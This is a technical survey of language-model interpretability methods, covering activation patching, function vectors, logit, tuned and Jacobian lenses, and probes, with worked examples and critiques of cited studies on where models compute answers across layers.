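In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the last token's state at layer 22 carried the condition. The donor with exchanged words and the number 8 never changed the answer, while the one with exchanged words and the number 3 almost always did. At layer 23 this reversed, and the donor with the 8 changed the answer 99% of the time and the donor with the 3 changed it 0% of the time. The change from condition to word took more layers in the other two models. Gemma-3-12B carried the condition at layers 27–28 of 48 and the word starting between layers 29 and 35,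 depending on the prompt's language. Qwen3-8B carried the condition at layers 23–27 of 36 and the word from layer 30. Thavarasa and Sukumar had set a criterion in advance for isolating the condition, and 17 of the 18 combinations of the three models and six languages met it.

They also swapped the state at the number, which still changed 83% of answers at layer 14 but none by layer 20. They infer that the model tests the condition at the number and then moves the outcome to the end. The swap can't establish that the model tests the condition there, because the swapped state also carries the number's identity.

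The step from condition to word was harder to isolate. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a method to find a few directions in the hidden state that, when replaced, would swap "dog" and "cat". The swap worked almost perfectly, but replacing the same directions had almost no effect on a different pair of words. If they had tested only the first pair, they would have mistaken a representation of particular words for a general mechanism that applies rules.

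Layer 14, 22 or 23 could be identified as the place where Gemma-3-4B follows this rule, depending on which token one swaps and what one counts as success. Other tasks are at least as spread out across layers. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) has Gemma-2 9B continue a pattern from examples of sums that are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Patching highlights layers 32, 36 and 39 at the final equals sign, and layers 35 and 38 at the answers in the examples. Hochman and colleagues found that factual recall can also need several layers, so this isn't unique to procedures.

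Reducing such a pattern to one peak layer can therefore mislead. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) swaps states between prompts with different instructions, measures the share of answers that change at each layer, and fits a single step to the results. That fit returns one layer even if the share rises in two stages. When a base model is compared with its descendant, the peak could jump from the first stage to the second because the second stage had become slightly stronger, even though neither stage had moved.

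### Function vectors

A model can also infer a procedure from examples. After "big: small, hot: cold, tall:", it usually continues with "short". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used such prompts to extract a vector that makes a model perform the same task without examples.

They first averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. Next they ran prompts in which they had shuffled the example answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They inserted one head's average output at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J they selected the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest effects across all tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs,

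$$v_{\text{task}} = \sum_{j \in A} \bar{a}_j^{\,\text{task}}, \qquad h_T^{\ell} \leftarrow h_T^{\ell} + v_{\text{task}}$$

where $A$ is the set of selected heads. The second expression adds the vector to the last token's state in a new prompt.

Todd and colleagues tested six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capitals, on questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. Without examples, GPT-J answered 5.5% correctly. Adding the function vector at layer 9 of 28 raised this to 57.5%. Adding the average hidden state instead of the selected heads' outputs raised it to only 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, adding the vector at layer 26 of 80 raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. For example, when the prompt was 'The word "x", means', adding the antonym vector raised GPT-J's rate of producing an antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

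Todd and colleagues found that function vectors worked when added in early-to-middle layers, but their effect dropped sharply in late layers. This suggests that the vector specifies a task that later layers then carry out. The capitals task uses the same vector for France and Japan, so the vector can't contain the answer, and the model still has to find the right capital. Looking up a fact and applying a rule may therefore share the step of specifying the task.

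Function vectors are much less reliable than these results suggest. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and related methods on up to 36 models. With the default settings, function vectors reached 90% of five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching for the best layer, number of heads and vector strength raised that share to 52%. The best layer varied widely. On the capitals task in Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors mostly work at the colons that precede an answer, and that they failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples.

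If a vector fails to work at some layer, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has no task representation there. Comparing models before and after post-training is even riskier. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models, but task vectors, which replace the whole hidden state, worked worse.

### Abstract rules in the middle layers

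A rule is abstract if the model represents it independently of the words that illustrate it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for such representations in patterns such as ABBA, which can appear as "cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil". They trained probes on what each layer adds to the residual stream when the model reads patterns made from one set of words, then tested the probes on patterns made from entirely different words. The probes recognized the pattern best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. The same trend appeared in five Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

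Since probes can recover information that a model does not use, Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the models. Skipping middle layers disturbed later layers the most. In Gemma3-12B-IT, they ranked attention heads by how much information the heads carried in pairs but not individually. The highest-ranked heads were mostly in the middle layers, and removing them first reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems faster than removing random heads. Removing the lowest-ranked heads first reduced accuracy the least.

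This is good evidence that the middle layers matter for reasoning, but it doesn't show that they matter because they hold abstract rules. The probes used word patterns, while the removal experiments used mathematics problems. The ranking also depends only on the size of each head's output, not its content. "Middle" is a loose term, since the region began relatively early in Qwen3-4B and the results for MLPs alone pointed to somewhat later layers.

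### When the effects of layers do not add up

Finding the important layers by patching them one at a time relies on an assumption of linearity, namely that the effect of several layers together is the sum of their separate effects. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, challenge this assumption. Suppose that copying a state at layer 3 raises the answer's probability by 0.02, copying one at layer 7 raises it by 0.03, and copying both raises it by 0.20. A map of single-layer effects would show two negligible layers. Each measurement would be correct, but ranking the layers by them would miss the combination that matters. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call such effects superadditive:

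$$f(\{i,j\}) > f(\{i\}) + f(\{j\})$$

They tested OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The donor prompt gave an instruction, such as to say whether an animal can fly, and then named an animal. The receiving prompt had a filler token in place of the instruction. They copied the state of the instruction's last token into the filler token at one or two layers, and measured the change in the answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top word, 1/2 for the second and so on.

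In the 1-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, patching layers 3 and 7 together worked best on the flying task, with a gain of 0.05. No single layer was among the ten best choices. This is plausibly because later tokens read the instruction at more than one depth, and the filler can't build the later-layer version itself because the prompt lacks the instruction. But for antonyms, layer 3 alone gave a gain of 0.14, as much as any pair. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that superadditivity is statistically significant for every model and task, but their tests give equally extreme results when the "pair" is one layer counted twice. The flying task supports patching layers in combination, but the evidence that superadditivity is universal is weak.

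Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced how information flows after the instruction, without replacing any states. If the model's nonlinear steps are held at their settings for a given input, its output is a sum of linear paths from the input tokens. They followed each attention head only to the token it attended to most, and kept the paths that ranked the correct answer among the top 100 words. Across three tasks (comparatives, antonyms and animal colors), the paths from the end of the instruction used nearly the same heads in layers 0 to 3 but different heads in later layers. They conclude that early layers form a representation of the task, which selects the pathway that later layers use to process the question.

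That would fit how function vectors work, but a causal test would have to change the early representation and check whether the later pathway changes too. Tasks with different answer words might use different late heads anyway.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also argue that base models already form these task representations and that instruction tuning lets them select pathways. In the flying task, the best pair of layers for the 1-billion-parameter model moved from 4 and 8 in the base model to 3 and 7 in both post-trained versions, while the gain fell from 0.17 to 0.05 or less. The instruction had its largest effect one layer earlier after post-training, but this does not show whether the answer itself formed earlier or later.

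## Reading the prediction at each layer with the logit lens

Patching experiments test whether a state can change an answer, and they need a new run for every state they test. The logit lens needs only one ordinary run. It takes the hidden state of the last token after layer $\ell$ and applies the model's own output step to it:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_T^{\ell})\right)$$

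The last layer's distribution, $p^{L}$, is the model's actual output, but the model never computes $p^{\ell}$ for any earlier layer. Using the lens at layer $\ell$ amounts to setting everything that later layers add to the residual stream to zero. How much omitting these additions matters depends on the model.

### A worked example with three words

A hypothetical model has four layers, hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of "the", "Paris" and "Rome". Its normalization rescales each state so that the squares of the two numbers average 1. The rows of $W_U$ are (2, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "Paris" and (1.5, 1.5) for "Rome".

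Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and the normalized state of its last token after layer 2 is (0.68, 1.24). The logits are 2 × 0.68 = 1.36 for "the", 2 × 1.24 = 2.48 for "Paris" and 1.5 × (0.68 + 1.24) = 2.88 for "Rome". The softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.12, 0.35 and 0.53, so the lens decodes "Rome" at this layer. The same calculation at every layer gives the following results.

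| Layer | Normalized state | Probability of "the", "Paris", "Rome" | Top word | Rank of "Paris" | Changes of top word still to come | Distance to final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.40, 0.20) | 0.57, 0.05, 0.38 | the | 3 | 2 | 1.68 |
| 2 | (0.68, 1.24) | 0.12, 0.35, 0.53 | Rome | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | (0.20, 1.40) | 0.05, 0.57, 0.38 | **Paris** | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | (−0.20, 1.40) | 0.03, 0.71, 0.26 | Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 |

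The commitment layer is the first layer where the top word matches the final answer and continues to match it in every later layer. Here it is layer 3. If the lens had also decoded "Paris" at layer 1, the commitment layer would still be 3, because "Rome" was the top word at layer 2. Some studies instead record the first layer where the answer becomes the top word, which can be earlier.

The last three columns capture progress that the commitment layer misses. "Paris" is already in second place at layer 2, so a study that asks when the answer enters the top two (or, with a real vocabulary, the top ten) will report an earlier layer. For the changes still to come, the usual summary over many prompts is the share of top words at a layer that differ from the final one. The last column is the convergence gap, which compares whole distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

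$$D^{\ell} = \sum_w p^{L}(w)\,\ln\frac{p^{L}(w)}{p^{\ell}(w)}$$

The gap is still 0.04 at layer 3 because layer 4 raises the probability of "Paris" from 57% to 71%. A model's top word can therefore stay the same while later layers change its probability.

Whether a prediction has a commitment layer also depends on which answer a study tracks. There is always one for the model's own final answer, but there is none for the correct answer when the model gets the question wrong, because the correct answer is not ranked first at the last layer.

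### Early guesses in GPT-2

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens by applying it to the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. The very early layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. After "GPT-3, an aut", for instance, the lens showed "oreceptor" before the model's final prediction of "oregressive". After "model with 175", it showed "million", but the final prediction was a comma (the paper has "billion"). In most cases, the model's final prediction already ranked high by the middle layers.

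The lens almost never decoded the input token itself, even after the first layer. The decoded distribution jumped away from the input at once and then moved smoothly toward the final output. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change, with early layers resembling the input and late ones the output. The jump looked smaller when measured from the input's side, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of a vocabulary of 50,257.

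In one example, a text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word became the lens's top prediction only in the very last layers. Until then, the model must have kept enough information to copy the word, but in a form the lens didn't decode. For this reason, nostalgebraist described the lens as showing only some of what the activations contain.

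The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation at the end. Its output would be the same, but the lens would return gibberish for the layers in between. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the previous state, which tends to preserve the coordinates, and training penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. Both are only tendencies, and other models follow them less closely.

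### The tuned lens

The raw logit lens fails on several model families. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, even with a variant that keeps the model's last layer. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often just the input token.

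The lens also systematically favored some words over others. Belrose and colleagues compared its average prediction over a large body of text with the model's average output. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits. A word's probability may therefore rise steadily through GPT-Neo's layers because the lens's bias against it shrinks, rather than because the model is accumulating evidence for it.

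They trace the problem to two causes. Later layers may add vectors whose average is far from zero, and the lens leaves that average out. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer, so the output step can misread an early state. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned offset $b_\ell$:

$$p^{\ell}_{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_T^{\ell} + b_\ell)\right)$$

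The offset $b_\ell$ approximates what later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the state to the last layer's coordinates. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer to minimize the KL divergence between the final output and the decoded distribution. In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the predictions had much less bias and matched the text much better than those of the raw lens.

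A translator trained to predict the model's final output can learn to use any information in an early state that correlates with that output, including information the model has not yet used.

### The J-lens and its refinements

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, avoids this target. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts a model is working with at a given layer, whether or not it is about to say them. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in an output changes when one slightly changes each number in an input. For each layer, the J-lens averages the Jacobians from that layer's state to the final state:

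$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_{t}^{\ell}}\right], \qquad p^{\ell}_{J} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_t^{\ell})\right)$$

The average covers 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, and includes the effect on the current position $t$ and every later position $t'$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

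Take a question about the color of the fourth planet from the Sun, for which the model has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens decoded "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers went on. The logit lens decoded "Mars" and "red" too, but produced only fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onward, with "Mars" crowded out of first place. Over six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the J-lens recovered it most reliably and the tuned lens least. (Edits along J-lens directions also changed answers more often.)

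*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) suggests this is because fitting a map to the final output captures whatever usually follows from a concept, including the results of later computation. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation, so it stays closer to what the state contains now. The review also stresses later positions, since "basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Michael Jordan" but likely to come eventually. Versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token outperformed the logit lens only slightly in quantitative tests.

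These strengths make the J-lens a poor tool for measuring commitment. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens matches the model's next-word prediction best at every depth, while the J-lens matches it less closely than even the raw logit lens through most of the network. The commitment layer therefore depends on both the model and the lens. On the question about Mars, changing only the lens would move that layer by a large part of the network. A comparison of a base model with its descendant means little unless it uses the same kind of lens for both.

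Two later versions are meant to make the J-lens more reliable. *R-lens* (2026) is based on the observation that errors accumulate when gradients are computed backward through many layers, which would explain the noisy readings in early layers. It simplifies the backward calculation by treating the normalization factor and part of each MLP's nonlinear function as constants, and by splitting the gradient evenly where an MLP multiplies two branches together. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", R-lens decoded "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the J-lens. The advantage grew with model size and disappeared in the smallest models.

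Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present the J++ lens as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*. It adopts the same rules and also addresses noise from token positions that contribute very erratic gradients to the average. It groups similar states into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. It also filters out spurious words after decoding. The J++ lens still uses one matrix per layer, and it recovered intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

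### Which words settle early

The tuned lens remains the natural choice for studying at which layer a model's next-word prediction forms. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied it to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third in the final output. Of the words ranked first after the first layer, almost 80% of the frequent ones and nearly all of the rare ones had been replaced by the last layer.

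The layer at which the model's final prediction first ranked highest depended on the kind of word. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B both have 32 layers, so their averages are easy to compare.

| Word that the model predicts | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | About layer 5 | About layer 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | About layer 20 | About layer 20 |
| Factual answer of one token | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
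| First token of a longer factual answer | Layer 25 | Layer 25 |

The factual rows include only questions that the model answered correctly. Within a longer answer, later tokens needed fewer layers. In three-token answers from Pythia-6.9B, the tokens first became the top prediction at around layers 27, 20 and 12. This is unsurprising, since "City" is easy to predict after "New York". Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token needs more layers than a one-token answer because the model also has to predict the rest of the name. However, longer answers did not take more layers when the models recalled a wrong answer, so the explanation may not be general. The order of the word types was similar when the researchers recorded the last time a word became the top prediction instead of the first.

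Gupta and colleagues also tested the lens against an intervention. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, the lens first shows the permitted options rising to the top ranks, usually within the first half of the layers, and then shows the model choosing between them. The researchers copied the answer-position state from a sentiment question, with the options "positive" and "negative", into a run on a question with the options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after a swap in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in later layers. The layer at which this changed closely matched the lens's estimate in three of the four models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, partly because words that weren't options, such as "neutral", were among the top choices.

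This is good support for what the tuned lens shows in the middle of the network, but the frequent words it shows in the first few layers are more doubtful. The raw logit lens ranks rare tokens highest there, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its failure in early layers. But Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the network the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect, and that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. If the same is true of Pythia, the early predictions largely reflect word frequencies that the lens has learned, regardless of the input.

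Gupta and colleagues considered a related concern, that training biases the lens toward common words. They showed that the lens gives frequent words about the same average probability at early layers as the model does in its final output, and that "the" was still often the top prediction after they cut its weight in training by a factor of 1,000. A constant offset that reflected average word frequencies would also produce the first result. The second is harder to explain this way, although even a weak training signal could make the offset favor "the". Decoding with the offset alone would be a more direct check.

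The doubt also affects the result that determiners settle early. If the lens decoded "the" at every early layer regardless of the text, the prediction would appear to settle very early whenever the model's final word was "the", no matter when the model had actually computed it.

### Factual answers that never reach the top ten

*MechLens* (Gao, 2026) reports that facts appear at a much later layer. Gao used the raw logit lens on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. For each question, Gao recorded the first layer at which the first token of the correct answer enters the top ten predictions. If the token doesn't enter the top ten before the last layer, Gao recorded the last layer.

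In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this happened for 702 questions (85.9%). Gao concludes that factual knowledge "crystallizes" abruptly at the end of the network. The share varied greatly between models. The last column below, calculated from Gao's averages, shows the mean layer for answers that appeared earlier.

| Model | Layers | Correct answers outside the top ten at every intermediate layer | Mean layer of the others |
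|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% | About 14 |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% | About 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% | About 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% | About 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% | About 23 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% | About 24 |

Gao's coding gives the same value to an answer that enters the top ten only at the last layer and one that never enters it, even in the final output. The second case must be common, because Qwen2.5-7B ranked the correct option first on only 22% of the questions in multiple-choice scoring. On sentiment classification, a control task, Pythia-6.9B and Gemma-7B scored 100% on the same measure because they couldn't do the task without examples. Gao therefore excludes both models from that comparison, but doesn't exclude from the factual results the questions that a model cannot answer.

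The first token can also be a poor proxy for a fact, because many TruthfulQA answers are whole sentences that may begin with a word such as "The" or "No". Gao found nearly the same share, 85.7%, with a tuned lens and takes this to rule out an artifact of the logit lens. For the remaining answers, however, the result seems to depend on the lens. On average, they first appeared at about layer 23 with the logit lens but at about layer 8 with the tuned lens. Such a gap would be expected if some of these answers began with frequent words that the tuned lens decodes early.

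These choices can explain why the results for Pythia-6.9B differ so much. Gao places 93.4% of correct answers at the last layer or at no layer, while Gupta and colleagues find that one-token facts first become the top prediction at layer 15 on average. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens, short factual answers and only questions that the model got right. Their design is better for studying when a model retrieves a fact it knows.

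Some of the delay is probably real. In models where most answers appeared before the end, such as Mistral-7B, they appeared about three-quarters of the way through. Sentiment and factual questions also gave different results in models that can do the control task. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 0.5% for sentiment and 84.9% for facts on matching samples of 200. But a sentiment question has only two possible answers, while a TruthfulQA answer can begin with almost any word, so the tasks differ in more than whether they ask for facts.

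Gao also reports that answers to questions about logical falsehoods appeared at layer 22.1 on average, while answers in categories such as history never appeared before layer 28. The interpretation is that a model can compute the first kind of answer but has to recall the second. The result may reflect a difference between procedural and factual answers, but confirming this would require a test in which the model answers both kinds of question correctly and the answers have the same form.

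Gao links the differences between families to their attention design. Pythia and Gemma use standard attention and have the highest shares, while Mistral limits each token's attention to a sliding window of recent tokens and has the lowest. This is only a correlation across a few models that also differ in training data and tokenizer. Mistral's window spans 4,096 tokens, far longer than a TruthfulQA question, so it cannot have restricted attention in these runs. It might still have influenced what the model learned in training.

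Other work on the same benchmark confirms that the layer-by-layer pattern varies between model families. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers in ten models. Both stayed low and then began to rise at the same layer. A sudden rise in the correct answer's probability is therefore weak evidence that the model has just retrieved a fact. The shared rise fits better with late layers turning candidate answers, right or wrong, into words.

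The variation has practical consequences for DoLa, a method meant to bring out factual answers by favoring words whose probability grows between an early layer and the last. In Da Silva and colleagues' tests, DoLa helped the original Llama 7B but did little or nothing for most newer models.

### Words that a lens cannot decode

A model can have an answer at a layer where the decoded list doesn't include it. For example, at the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. After "Michael Jordan", the R-lens decoded "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. *R-lens* also reports that, in nearly all models, removing the directions the R-lens finds for intermediate concepts reduced accuracy more than removing those found by the J-lens or logit lens, so at least some of these early words reflect information that the model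 uses.

All of these lenses are also limited by scoring single tokens, since many concepts take several. In a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens showed only the fragments "black" and "ext", and a reader had to guess the rest. An answer that the model represents as one concept may not match any single token in its vocabulary until late layers prepare the first token for output. This may partly explain the long delay for the first token of a multi-token answer.

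If fine-tuning changed how the middle layers represent information, a logit lens would show the prediction settling at a later layer and a wider convergence gap, even if every computation still happened at the same layer. Gao's pilot test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found a change in the opposite direction. The share of answers that ranked outside the top ten at every intermediate layer fell from 85.9% to 37.3%. This could mean that fine-tuning made retrieval happen earlier, made the intermediate states easier to read with the lens, or made more of the final answers correct.

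A tuned lens trained on the base model can be applied to the fine-tuned model to check whether fine-tuning changed the coordinates. Belrose and colleagues did this with LLaMA 13B and Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, combining LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's unembedding. On chat conversations, this lens did not perform significantly differently from one trained on Vicuna. On general text, its predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those of the Vicuna-trained lens. For this pair, fine-tuning mostly preserved the coordinates.

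## When a readable answer is not the one the model uses

A lens can miss an answer the model already has, and it can also show a word that plays no part in the answer. To tell whether a readable word matters, an experimenter has to change it and see how the model responds. Zahedi and colleagues both read and changed the same hidden states in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers.

### The same word at two tokens

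Their clearest case is a two-hop question, in which the model needs one fact to reach another. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it can go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Gemma correctly completed 25 of 46 such prompts about U.S. cities and 30 of 51 about cities around the world, where the intermediate step is a country. The analysis covers only the prompts it completed correctly.

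"Texas" is readable in two places. At the city token, the J-lens ranks the U.S. state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, while the logit lens does so only from layer 22. At the last token, "is", the J-lens ranks the state in its top five from layer 23 and the capital from layer 27. We would expect this order if the model recalled Texas first and then its capital, but we can't tell from it which copy of "Texas" the model uses.

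To find out, Zahedi and colleagues exchanged one word for another inside a hidden state $h$:

$$h_{\text{edited}} = h + s\,|c|\,v_{\text{new}} - c\,v_{\text{old}}, \qquad c = v_{\text{old}}^{\top}h$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ are vectors of length 1 that represent the old and new words, and $c$ is the component of $h$ along $v_{\text{old}}$. Suppose $c$ is 3 for "Texas". With a strength $s$ of 4, the edit removes those 3 units and adds 12 along the direction for "California", leaving the rest of $h$ unchanged. The edit succeeds if the model now answers "Sacramento".

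| Edit | U.S. questions | World questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the U.S. state or country at the city token, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same exchange with logit lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Exchange the city itself at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| Exchange the U.S. state or country at the last token, J-lens directions | At most 8% | At most 22% |

The J-lens edit at the city token worked about as often as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other city. Random edits never worked. This is strong evidence that the model uses the "Texas" at the city token.

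For the world questions, swapping the country at the city token redirected almost every answer, which suggests that the model used the country to find the capital. The lens alone would have pointed to a memorized direct link from city to capital, because at the last token the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases.

The evidence that the model does not use the "Texas" at the last token is somewhat weaker. On the Dallas question, the edit there made the model answer "California", which is not what we would expect if the model were still working out the capital from that word. But the edit changes only one direction, and the model could use a version of "Texas" that lies in another.

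### The handoff

Replacing the whole hidden state shows the layer at which the answer stops depending on the city token. In the Dallas question, replacing the state at "Dallas" with the one at "Oakland" changed the answer at layers up to 24 but had no effect from layer 25 onward. At the last token, the same kind of replacement changed the answer only from layer 25 onward. The handoff layer for this question is therefore 25, by which point the information needed for the answer has moved from "Dallas" to later tokens.

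A word can remain readable long after the handoff. On the Dallas question, "Texas" became the J-lens's top word at the city token only at layer 28, three layers later. A study that recorded only top words would place the intermediate step at a layer where editing that token no longer affects the answer.

For single facts, such as a country's capital, the edits in the same model stopped working after layers 21 to 22, so the layer where the handoff happens depends on the question as well as the weights.

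A similar handoff can occur between successive steps of reasoning. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that reasons through a series of hidden vectors instead of written words. Replacing the first vector with one from a problem that had a different intermediate result made the model give the other problem's answer in 90.1% of cases. The rate fell for later replacements, to 0.5% at the fifth latent step and zero at the sixth.

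### Two directions for one word

The logit lens and the J-lens give different directions for the same word. The logit lens direction for "Tokyo" is that word's row of the unembedding matrix, $u_w$. The J-lens direction is $J_\ell^{\top}u_w$, the direction in which a small change at layer $\ell$ would most increase the word's score, given the average effect of the layers above. Zahedi and colleagues compared the two directions for 203 words. The average cosine between them rose from 0.06 at layer 8, where they were almost perpendicular, to 0.79 at layer 33.

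They tested which direction suits each of two edits, using prompts with five worked examples. The first edit, a push, scales a word's direction to the length of the last token's hidden state and adds it to that state. It succeeded if the word became the top prediction. The second was the exchange described above, applied with a strength of 2 at the token that names the country, product or other input.

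| Task | Push works from layer (logit lens) | Push works from layer (J-lens) | J-lens exchange at its best layer | Replacing the whole hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7 | 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 6 | 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 7 | 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 8 | 27 | 1% | 88% |

A push counted as working from the first layer where it succeeded on at least 90% of items. Random pushes succeeded at most 4% of the time, and random exchanges at most 1%.

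The logit lens direction is good for changing what the model is about to output because, when added to the last token, it stays in the residual stream until the unembedding matrix scores it. The J-lens direction is better for changing the information used at later tokens. Exchanging words along the logit lens directions succeeded only 2% and 16% of the time on the two fact tasks, even at the layers where it worked best.

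Neither kind of exchange worked for antonyms or translation, even though replacing the whole state usually did. The hidden state evidently contained the word, but the J-lens couldn't read it in the early layers. Zahedi and colleagues think this is because the J-lens averages over contexts, which works for a name with one consistent meaning but not for a word with many senses, such as "flat". If they had tested only these exchanges, they might have wrongly concluded that the token didn't matter.

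### A multiplication that the lens reads late

Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, found a case in which patching located an answer before the logit lens did. He was responding to an experimenter who had translated Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states into sentences to study how the model multiplies. At layer 20 of 28, the only layer for which the translation tool was available, the translations seemed to hint at the digits the model would write, but the logit lens gave those digits almost no probability.

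Batson recorded hidden states on prompts such as "For example 7x24=168" and patched them into other multiplications, at the equals sign and the digits that followed. When he patched at layer 20, the model was very unlikely to give the patched-in answer. The probability of that answer rose from layer 22 and reached its maximum by layer 24, where the logit lens readout had barely begun to change. He suggested that the answer might already be fully computed at that point and that a change of coordinates might make it visible.

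A patch from a single prompt can't fully establish this, because the state might also carry the numbers being multiplied, which later layers could still process. Batson therefore also patched in averages, including the average hidden state over all problems whose answers had a given digit in a given position. Averaging blurs the individual numbers but keeps what the problems have in common, so the success of this patch is better evidence that the state carried the digit itself.

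A linear probe was also misleading for this calculation, but its signal came too early, whereas the logit lens's came too late. The probe predicted the output digit correctly in 50.8% of cases at layer 20, but it was about as confident at layer 5, where the model had probably not done any multiplication. By then, attention can already have moved the numbers to the position being probed, and a probe can learn to predict digits from them.

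### What a probe can find without the model using it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes find only information that a model needs. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, much as they did when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Accuracy dropped to about 60% when the networks started from random word embeddings instead of pretrained ones, which means that much of the tense information came from the pretrained embeddings.

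*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) provides similar evidence from an intervention on language models. It identifies a direction that linearly encodes a count and changes the hidden state along it. This never made any tested model give the other prompt's answer, at any depth. Small edits don't fully explain the failure, since one edit moved the state by 57% of the distance between two genuine count states. Replacing the full state at the last layer produced the other prompt's answer in all 20 trials per model, as it must.

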